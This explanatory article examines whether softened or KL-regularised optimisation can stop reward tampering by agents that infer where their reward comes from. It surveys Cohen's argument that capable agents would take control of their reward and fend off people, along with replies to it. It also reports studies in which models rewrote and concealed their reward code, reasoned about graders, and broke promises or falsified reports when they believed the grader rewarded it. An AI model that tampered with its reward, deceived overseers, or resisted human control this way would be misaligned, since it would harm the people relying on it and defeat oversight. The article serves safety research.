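# Can soft or regularised optimisation limit harm from an agent that infers where its reward comes from?

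## Reward signals, proxies and softened optimisation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by scoring its actions. A scoring process returns a number, called the reward signal, and a training algorithm makes the actions that earned high numbers more likely. Training changes the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs and robots, and to turn language models that predict text into assistants.

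The reward signal is only a proxy for what the designers want, and a capable agent may work out where the signal comes from. It may then find that interfering with the scoring process yields more reward than doing the task. One response is to redesign the agent's objective so that interference brings no gain. Soft or regularised optimisation keeps the objective but makes the agent pursue it less strongly, for instance by having it choose at random among good actions or by penalising it for straying from a trusted policy. The central question is whether these methods remove the incentive to interfere or only make interference less likely.

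*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a fictional robot that cleans an office. Suppose the robot carries a camera, and at the end of each shift a program counts the messes in the camera's pictures and gives a higher score for fewer messes. The designers want a clean office, and a number that measured this correctly would be the true reward. The program's score is the proxy reward, the imperfect measure on which the robot trains. Designers settle for proxies because no sensor gives them complete information. The camera records only part of the office, from one side, for part of the time.

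### Hacking and tampering

Suppose two office-cleaning robots earn the same high score because their cameras show few messes, though much of the office is still dirty. One has learned to end its shift facing the tidiest wall. The other has put tape over its lens. Both are reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly by the true reward. Only the second is also reward tampering, which means influencing the process that produces the reward.

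A robot that chooses a flattering camera angle exploits the scoring process as the designers built it, since a camera on a moving robot is supposed to point in many directions. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from tampering by how the facts that matter for the task relate to what the scoring program sees. That relation may vary within a range the designers intended, as when an agent turns its head, but tampering pushes it outside the range. With tape over the lens, the camera may still work and show whatever is in front of it, but the picture no longer depends on the mess. If the robot also steers by that camera, the tape stops it from seeing where it is going, which Everitt and colleagues count as a partial restraint. That restraint is absent if the camera is used only for scoring.

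Besides tampering with the camera, the robot might alter the scoring program's code or pressure the people who correct the program's mistakes. Amodei and colleagues find the case involving people especially worrying because it gives an agent an incentive to coerce or harm someone. An older name for much of this tampering is wireheading. Everitt and colleagues give a real example from 1954, when Olds and Milner placed electrodes in rats' brains and the rats pressed a button that stimulated their pleasure centres until they forgot to eat and sleep.

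The border between the two categories is not sharp. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of hacking and note that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if its inputs recorded the effects. For example, if a program reliably deducted points for tape on the lens, taping would be just another low-scoring action. Recent work such as *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) still uses separate names for exploiting a badly specified objective and for manipulating the reward channel directly. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one may not fix the other. For instance, a robot that gains nothing from taping its lens can still exploit the objective by parking facing the wall.

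### Why proxies fail under pressure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. In an ordinary office, the amount of cleaning the robot does may rise and fall with the amount of bleach it uses, so bleach use looks like a fair measure of work. But a robot rewarded for each litre it uses may pour bleach down the drain. The correlation held for the behaviour people had observed, and strong optimisation moves the robot outside that range.

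Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Their example is a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. The first proxy is unhackable only because the robot has eight fixed plans to choose from, one for each set of rooms it could clean.

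Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy that ranks some policies above others is unhackable only if it ranks them all exactly as the true reward does. They conclude that designers who optimise rewards must prevent hacking by limiting the available policies or the optimisation.

This result follows from randomising between two policies. If a proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both the proxy and the true reward, and some policy is worst by both. An agent can toss a weighted coin once at the start to decide which of the two to follow, and varying the weight produces every score in between. Suppose another policy scores the same as a coin weighted 70% towards the best policy by the proxy, but only the same as a 40% coin by the true reward. A 55% coin would then score lower than that policy by the proxy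 but higher by the true reward, so the proxy would be hackable. The two weights must therefore match for every policy, which means the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents that cannot remember a coin toss. They also show that it holds when considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

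This result shows only that hacking is possible, and a single misordered pair of policies is enough for it to apply. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a low score for solving climate change counts against a dishwashing proxy, even though no robot will discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing that a proxy is hackable does not establish whether the policy it produces is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

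*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a more forgiving definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. Under this definition, hacking means that optimisation has left people worse off than before, which is closer to what a designer would worry about. Most softening methods also rely on a reference policy.

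### Soft optimisation and the price of departure

Soft optimisation deliberately stops short of picking the highest-scoring action or policy. GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on an AI safety research forum, lists "regularized optimization" among the many other names for this approach. In the entry's example, a system asked to paint one car pink should paint the car and stop, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

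Asking only for a good enough score does not rule out extreme plans. As a post on GreaterWrong points out, a rule that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success also accepts one that uses extreme means to reach 99.999999%. Capping the reward is not enough either. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a cap would stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes, because a robot that sees no messes already gets the maximum reward.

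These rules include no notion of normal behaviour. A base policy supplies one. It is a trusted or pre-existing policy, such as the habits of human cleaners, and the softened agent stays close to it. A quantiliser does this by sampling from the better-scoring actions that the base policy might take. Training with a KL penalty keeps the agent close by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance between the agent's policy and the base policy.

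The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy β it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / β(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. For each action one takes the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes it, and then averages these logarithms over what the new policy does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical, and infinite if the new policy ever does something the base policy never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, offer a way to picture it. Someone watches the actions and wonders which of the two policies is producing them. If it is the new one, the KL divergence is the average amount of evidence the watcher gains for the right answer.

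KL divergence in nats converts directly into probabilities. Suppose the robot covers its lens in a fraction p of its shifts under the base policy, and in every shift under a new policy. The new policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base policy rules out every course of action that leaves the lens clear and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1/p. The logarithm in the formula is then ln(1/p) for everything the robot does, so its average, the divergence, is also ln(1/p). *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a database paper that uses the same result for scanned text, contains a short proof that no smaller divergence is possible.

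A limit of 10 nats on divergence from the base policy lets an agent guarantee an event that the base policy produces about once in 22,000 times, since e^10 is roughly 22,026. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent can guarantee an event with a probability of about one in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues used these two limits in an experiment with a language model, and applied them to the whole conversation. Divergence accumulates across actions, so even a strict-looking limit of 0.04 nats per action allows slightly more than 10 nats over 256 actions.

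Making a rare event merely likely costs far less than making it certain. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) uses the formula for two outcomes: raising an event from base probability δ to probability p costs

p ln(p/δ) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − δ) ).

Raising the one-in-22,000 event to even odds takes a KL divergence of about 4.3 nats, and raising it to one in ten takes about 0.67. Under a fixed KL limit, the probability an event can reach falls only slowly as the event becomes rarer under the base policy. With a limit of 1 nat, a one-in-a-million event can reach about 9.5%, and a one-in-a-trillion event can still reach about 4.3%. Cohen and colleagues write that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. By this formula, this holds only when the limit is small compared with ln(1/δ).

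KL divergence also measures departure from the base policy, not harm. Researchers who train language models watch it closely, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), partly because a very large value can reveal a bug. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence, and that other changes add divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward. The result of Skalse and colleagues still applies under a KL limit, because it covers any set of policies that has volume, and the policies within a given KL distance of a base policy form such a set if the base policy gives every action a nonzero probability. An imperfect proxy therefore remains hackable within the limit, although the limit can restrict how far the hacking goes.

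### Inference, incentive and action

For the robot to tape over its lens on purpose, it must infer that its score depends on the camera, stand to gain from acting on that knowledge, and have a decision rule that selects that action. Designers can intervene at each of these points.

Intervening on inference means keeping the agent from understanding how its reward arises. Amodei and colleagues suggest a training technique for this, called "adversarial blinding". The robot would still gain from a covered lens, so the protection lasts only until the robot works out where its reward comes from.

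Intervening on incentive means changing which goals the agent has reason to pursue. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase the reward it observes. They look for objectives under which tampering is no longer such a goal. Amodei and colleagues had earlier sketched the same idea as "variable indifference", where an agent maximises its reward without trying to influence what the reward function is. If this works, tampering no longer serves the agent's objective, however much the agent knows or however clever it becomes.

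Softening changes how the robot chooses an action. The robot may know exactly how much reward the tape would give, and the tape may still have the highest score, but the softened rule only makes the robot less likely to pick it.

A change counts as removal if, afterwards, tampering no longer raises the quantity the agent optimises, whatever the agent infers. Containment leaves that gain in place but makes tampering rarer or less harmful, through the agent's ignorance or a softened optimisation rule. Physical barriers are a borderline case. If a perfect barrier protected the scoring program, the robot would be unable to tamper and so, by the definition of Everitt and colleagues, would have no instrumental goal to do so. Barriers still belong with containment, because the reward for getting through remains, and Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep up indefinitely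 with more capable agents, which may find ways around most defences.

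## Why a capable agent may conclude that the reward itself is its goal

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent would work out where its reward comes from and would then have a reason to take control of the scoring process and keep people away from it. Cohen explained the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

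### A perfect measure and a camera

Cohen's thought experiment sets aside the problem of flawed proxies by assuming a magic box that displays a number between zero and one, which always accurately measures how good the world is. Engineers want an agent to raise this number, so they point a camera at the box, run a program that recognises the digits, and send the result to the agent as its reward.

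The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. The reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. Cohen calls the first explanation the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is. Other proximal models place the source of reward closer still, in a wire or a memory cell. All of these models fit the agent's past observations equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

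The agent can test the two models by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the distal model. The agent's conclusion is correct, since its reward does depend on what the camera sees. If it chooses actions to maximise reward, it no longer needs the box. Exploiting a badly written objective is commonly called "specification gaming". Cohen dislikes the term because it suggests that a more careful specification would have prevented the problem, even though the designers in this example measured exactly the right thing.

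Someone could take the paper away, so the agent also has a reason to guard it. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a public summary from the University of Oxford, describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could remove it. The agent can always use more energy to make the camera a little safer, but people need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen told Hear This Idea that such an agent would act to cut its risk of losing maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, even if that meant defending against comets. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that making maximal long-term reward nearly certain requires extensive control over threats to the agent, including threats from people.

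The podcast's hosts asked why the agent would not overwrite the number in its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch the agent off, so overwriting it would earn little reward in the long run unless the agent also secured the computer. By the same reasoning, an agent too weak to resist people earns more reward by behaving well, so its good behaviour is poor evidence that it has no incentive to tamper.

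### The update in numbers

The office-cleaning robot can stand in for the agent with the magic box. Under the office hypothesis, the robot's score is high when the office is clean. Under the camera hypothesis, the score is high when the camera's picture shows no mess. Suppose the robot starts out strongly in favour of the office hypothesis, giving it a probability of 99% and the camera hypothesis 1%. Bayes' rule tells the robot how to revise these odds after each score:

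new odds = old odds × P(score | camera hypothesis) / P(score | office hypothesis),

where the odds are those of the camera hypothesis against the office hypothesis, initially 1 to 99.

On an ordinary shift the lens is clear, the robot cleans the office, and the picture shows a clean office. Under both hypotheses, the probability of a high score is 99%, because the scoring program occasionally fails. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.99/0.99, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. Even a thousand such shifts would not help the robot tell which hypothesis is true.

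Now the robot leaves the office dirty and covers the lens with a photograph of a clean floor. Under the camera hypothesis, a high score still has a probability of 99%. Under the office hypothesis, only a fault could produce a high score, and the probability of that is 1%. The score comes back high because the program counts messes in pictures. The ratio of the two probabilities is 99, so a single test raises the probability of the camera hypothesis from 1% to 50%. A second test with the same result raises it to 99%.

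With a real camera, the robot can get this evidence without deliberately testing for it. If the camera covers only part of the office, the robot will sometimes leave a mess out of view and still get a high score, which supports the camera hypothesis. The magic box is the hard case for the agent because its measure is perfect, so ordinary experience provides no such evidence.

Whether a deliberate test is worth making depends on how long the robot expects to work. Suppose honest cleaning earns 0.8 points per shift. A covered lens earns 1 point if the camera hypothesis is true and nothing if the office hypothesis is true, and for simplicity one trial settles the matter. If the robot gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, the possible gain of 0.2 points per shift averages 0.002, while the trial risks an average loss of 0.792 points. The trial is worth making if the robot has more than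 396 shifts ahead of it. With only five shifts left, it is worth making only if the robot gives the camera hypothesis a probability of at least 44%. A smaller trial that loses 0.01 points, such as covering a corner of the lens, would make up for that loss on average in about five shifts.

Cohen makes the same point without the arithmetic in a forum comment. Even if an agent finds the intended interpretation of its reward much more plausible, wireheading is worth trying "just in case", because testing it sacrifices little and the future is long.

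### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only to an agent that forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays each of a long series of unfamiliar video games fifty times. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to guess what earns points and check the guess. An agent without this ability may never consider the camera hypothesis. Cohen accepts that a policy trained for one narrow task can perform it well without reasoning about reward. A robot that only cleans one office might be an example.

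The argument also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising the value of information. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce such agents, but has deliberately designed one that violates this assumption. This pessimistic agent considers many models of the world that fit its past and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. For almost any novel plan, some model predicts disaster, so the agent avoids unfamiliar experiments and could hold the camera hypothesis for years without testing it. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead.

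The argument also fails if the agent is biased strongly enough towards the intended reading. Cohen thinks a chess program is, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer and a physical signal. If the program gave the complicated explanation a probability of one in a billion, then with the payoffs used above it would take about four billion shifts for the expected gain from a test to make up for the reward lost by running it. But a robot that works among cameras and computers has to understand them anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity to what it already knows.

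One of the hosts suggested training such a bias by covering the camera a few times and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that a slightly longer proximal model would still fit, in which reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "does not count" button. He would like researchers to find out whether enough such additions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider.

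The argument also assumes that the agent gives up little reward by running tests, compared with the rewards at stake. This assumption fails for a myopic agent, one that cares only about its next few rewards. But an agent that cares only about rewards before a timer runs out might gain by breaking the timer, so a safe time limit must be shorter than the time the agent would need to break it.

The remaining assumptions are that the agent has some way to gain lasting control of its reward, and that a much more capable agent would beat people who try to stop it, if it can win at all. Cohen has proposed breaking the first assumption by sealing the agent in a room with a human operator. The agent can only display text, the operator gives the rewards, and the agent cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. It would gain nothing from influencing events outside, but it would still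 have a reason to manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers, so the proposal counts as containment.

If people could reliably defeat an agent's attempt to seize control, the attempt would not be worthwhile. Using other AI systems as guards may not ensure that people win. Cohen points out that if the guards also want to maximise reward, a more capable agent can offer them maximal reward for ever in return for not intervening. Successful opposition would limit how an agent can act on its conclusion about the camera, but would not change that conclusion.

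### Turner's objection

All this assumes that the agent chooses its actions in order to get reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning need not produce such an agent. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The robot would be one if it chose a high score with a taped lens and a dirty office over a low score with a clean office.

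In Turner's account, reward acts on a policy from outside. If someone presses a reward button when a robot picks up litter, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. If those computations did not involve the button, the update does not create a desire for the button. The robot may later learn exactly how the button works and still have no reason to press it. Like a person avoiding an addictive drug, it may even have a reason to refuse, because pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and turn it into a robot that no longer tidies up.

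Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, Turner argues, yet most people do not make fitness their goal. Selection for reward also favours everything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red things.

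As with the office and camera hypotheses, the evidence fits both possibilities equally well. Cohen expects the agent to run experiments to decide between them. Turner instead expects the order of training to determine which goal the agent adopts, because the agent develops motives such as wanting a clean floor before it knows anything about reward, and then protects those motives.

Even if Turner is right, an agent that doesn't have reward as its goal may still tamper with the reward signal. The essay quotes Quintin Pope as saying that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values.

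### Replies to Turner

Cohen told Hear This Idea that the dispute is partly about words. Cohen uses "reward" to mean whatever an agent treats as evidence about what it should be doing. Saying that a program wants to win at chess is then the same as saying that it is certain its reward comes from winning. In these terms, Turner describes agents with an enormous bias towards the interpretation of reward that their designers intended, which leaves open what would give a general-purpose agent such a bias.

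Cohen's more substantial reply is that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks must find out what counts as success while it works, so it has to watch for some signal. An assistant might learn to treat the words "perfect, that's great" as that signal. It hears those words through a microphone, and it can interfere with what the microphone picks up. Cohen also doubts that an agent could gain reward far better than any person without trying to.

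Cohen argues that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could instead test a policy on imagined situations and correct it before they arise.

A simple training algorithm that does no planning can also produce a policy that pursues reward. Suppose a network with a memory plays many rounds of a game with two levers. Only one lever gives a reward, and which one it is changes from time to time. Training can teach the network to try the other lever after a few failures, and it will keep doing this after training ends and its weights stop changing. The network now tracks its recent rewards and acts to get more.

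A later note limits Turner's essay to methods that adjust action probabilities directly, without a learned model of the world. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would wirehead, but considers this irrelevant to real systems. The essay also leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before it receives any reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. For this reason, Turner has since dropped the argument from the order of training, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a reward optimiser.

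In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe training as a competition between motives, which strengthens those that produce well-rewarded behaviour. An agent that wants reward can reach the highest score, but so can one that behaves well in training to gain power later, or one with a combination of narrower habits and aims. Which of them emerges depends on other influences, such as how simple a motive is and what the model learned before reinforcement learning. If the reward is flawed, an agent with exactly the motives its designers intended earns less than any of these.

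Mallen and Shlegeris also give a reason to expect general motives such as reward-seeking. In a new training environment, an agent that relies on a patchwork of habits may have none that fits, even if it knows which action would earn reward. Training then strengthens whatever general motive picks that action. This pressure towards general motives is weaker if training uses only a few kinds of reward, and developers rarely train an AI to the highest possible score. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motives, and that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards.

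Turner's argument refutes the claim that agents trained by reinforcement want reward by definition, but it does not make reward-seeking unlikely. Olli Järviniemi took a similar view in a favourable review beneath Turner's post. He thought various forms of reward-seeking were very likely but was uncertain how deep they would go. Behaviour can distinguish reward-seeking from other motives only when they call for different actions, so OpenAI has tested models by making them choose between what a grader rewards and what another authority wants.

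### Stopping the training early

If training gradually fits an agent's motives to its reward, the amount of training matters. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) examines this for a hypothetical "brain-like" AI with two learning processes. One updates its beliefs about the world, as when a person learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

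Byrnes argues that the longer the second process runs, the more closely the agent's desires match the reward function, including its errors. Byrnes calls too close a match over-sculpting. If human feedback is part of the reward, an over-sculpted agent might threaten people's families to get praise. On this account, Turner's robot that likes clean floors and Cohen's robot that guards its camera could be the same robot after different amounts of training.

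One remedy is to stop updating the agent's desires at some point, which is a form of softening that limits the amount of training. The agent would have to keep updating its beliefs to remain useful, so it could still discover what its score depends on. Whether it acted on that discovery would depend on the desires it had when the updates stopped. If it wanted clean floors, it would gain nothing by covering the lens and would have no incentive to tamper, but stopping early does not ensure that it wants clean floors.

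Byrnes considers simple early stopping too crude, because an agent may learn the unwanted motive before the intended one. Early stopping works in ordinary machine learning when a model learns the true pattern first and the noise later. But "don't get caught being misleading" is probably easier to learn than "don't be misleading", because people react when they catch a lie. If so, the agent learns the wrong lesson from its first update, and stopping earlier can't prevent that.

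More selective limits might do better. For example, Byrnes suggests that people learn compassion from others who are physically present and do not unlearn it when those others are out of sight. An agent might also protect its desires by avoiding certain experiences, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes for fear of addiction. This helps only if its desires are already good, because the same caution would stop people from correcting bad ones.

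Stopping early also has drawbacks. The agent's final desires may depend on accidents of its training, which makes them hard to predict. Byrnes considers this minor compared with the problem of applying a vague concept such as "human flourishing" to unfamiliar situations. A person can consult their own moral reactions in such situations, but an AI without them might extend the concept in ways that people would find plainly wrong.

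Byrnes regards this as largely separate from KL penalties, which act on behaviour, not desires. A desire can exist for years without affecting behaviour, as Byrnes's own wish to visit Paris has. An agent could therefore keep a wish to control the reward signal despite a penalty on unusual behaviour, and act on it when an opportunity arises. Byrnes also expects useful advanced AI to need unusual strategies, which such a penalty would discourage.

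### What weaker action selection changes

Quantilisers and KL penalties can affect the step in which an agent deliberately tests the camera hypothesis, because testing is an action. They make an unusual test less likely and reduce its value. If the robot expects to use a covered lens in only one shift in a hundred, it needs about 40,000 shifts, rather than 396, to make up for the reward lost in the trial. Neither method prevents the agent from thinking of the hypothesis or changes how strongly a high score with a covered lens supports it.

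However, the robot can learn the same thing by accident. Suppose somebody's coat hides a dirty office from the camera in one shift in a hundred. Over 300 shifts, the chance of at least one such accident is about 95%, and two high scores from a hidden office are enough to raise the probability of the camera hypothesis from 1% to 99%. A language model might learn this without an accident, since its training data may describe how its developers train models.

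Once the robot believes the camera hypothesis, taping the lens moves from near the bottom of its ranking of actions to the top. Softening must then limit how often the robot acts on that ranking, and how well it does so depends on the base policy. Cohen and colleagues found that a KL limit may constrain an agent very little in unfamiliar situations if the base policy is a learned imitation of people. Even with a trustworthy base policy, the inference can make taping more likely. A quantiliser that samples from the best-scoring 1% of what human cleaners do would almost never tape its lens while it believed the office hypothesis. After switching to the camera hypothesis, it could do so up to a hundred times as often as the cleaners.

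## Evidence that trained models reason about their graders

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) described the first known language model to go from mild reward hacking to reward tampering without any training on tampering. Researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it access to a version of its own code, including its reward code. The model rewrote its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. The researchers made tampering easy to think of by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private scratchpad for planning.

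Later studies look for the reasoning that would come before tampering, and they look for it in training that nobody designed to encourage cheating.

### Metagaming in o3

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives researchers a partial view of how they reach a decision. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares o3's chains of thought at successive stages of reinforcement learning. This training aimed to make o3 more capable and came before any safety training.

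Schoen and Nitishinskaya borrow the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game, and use it for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a task describes. For example, a model asked for a software fix may reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work. Such reasoning counts even if the model is wrong about the grader or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or talking to a real user. o3 often wavered between these.

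An automated monitor flagged chains of thought that contained metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted a narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model recognises that someone is testing its alignment. In alignment tests, this rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples during training, although the training included no such tests. It stayed at zero in tests of hard engineering work. Metagaming as a whole rose in both kinds of test.

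They then examined five environments closely. In one, the model gets an impossible coding task, and the test is whether it falsely reports success. In another, called Log Falsification, the model has to record values that break a limit, while being pushed hard towards a goal it can't reach if it records them honestly. In the third, the model answers knowledge questions after learning that a high score will have an unwelcome result, such as OpenAI not deploying it. The fourth is a survey about possible upgrades, which a safety board may refuse, and the fifth is a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

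Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in Log Falsification the share of samples with metagaming climbed steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives mattered more. Mentions of being in an evaluation became more frequent during training when a high score on the knowledge questions would block deployment. There was no such increase when a low score would block deployment and the model therefore had no incentive to underperform.

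The model also searched its environment for a grader increasingly often. But metagaming did not reliably make it behave better or worse. In the upgrade survey, the model considered a growing range of ideas about what might earn reward, while its rate of misaligned actions ended close to its starting level. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare across the training environments during this period, so the model was not simply repeating hacks that had often earned reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that more recent training runs show the same rise in metagaming.

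These counts can miss some cases because the model sometimes used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers found these only after extensive reading by hand. The counts can also include innocent cases. Someone who sets a task may want the model to think about how they will assess the answer, because that is part of knowing what a good answer is. Whether such reasoning falls outside the task's story depends on what the person had in mind, which the model can only guess. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

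### Planting opposite beliefs

A model that mentions graders does not necessarily act on what it thinks they reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do so in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match. This method can detect reward-seeking even when the chain of thought never mentions a grader.

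Stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not work well, because the model may disbelieve the statement or think it is a test. In one example, a model sided with users against a stated grader preference because it reasoned that the real graders would reward this.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, written as though a certain claim were true. One is a screencast script in which the speaker explains that graders see a particular coding style as a sign of expertise. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

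A model's response to a single planted belief is still ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and begins to use them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes too. This problem arose in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

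The remedy is to give a second authority the opposite preference and to train two copies of the model. Copy A learns that the grader wants double quotes and users want single quotes. Copy B learns the reverse. The measure is then

grader gap = rate of double quotes in copy A − rate of double quotes in copy B.

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader and −100 for one that always follows users. If a model tends to use double quotes for an unrelated reason, both rates go up and the gap stays near zero.

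A rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers convert each rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting, and average the results on that scale.

The experiments covered three style choices: quotation marks, two ways of building a list, and two ways of handling errors. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Each copy of a model trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each of the two authorities in conflict.

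### Checking the method

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. One learned to please graders, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it did so for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training.

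A second check used two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded the models for code that passed tests, and they learned to edit the test files. When the models chose between ways of building a list, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the stronger reward hacker of the two.

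Because the planted documents never mentioned editing test files, Højmark and colleagues infer that the models learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders as well as a particular trick.

### Results for o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from o3's capabilities training, again without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of style choice, pair of authorities and direction of belief. They then ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

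The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three rival authorities. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This suggests that o3 became more responsive to the grader rather than to authority in general. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or remembered them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither accounted for the growth. The effect was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises, and the researchers do not know why.

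Quotation marks are harmless, so a second version of the experiment tested honesty instead. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted tool. To get the access rights it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

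The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for the early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the late checkpoint, but only about twice as high for the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

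The 87% figure is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which is why Højmark and colleagues worry that its good behaviour may depend on what it thinks someone is checking.

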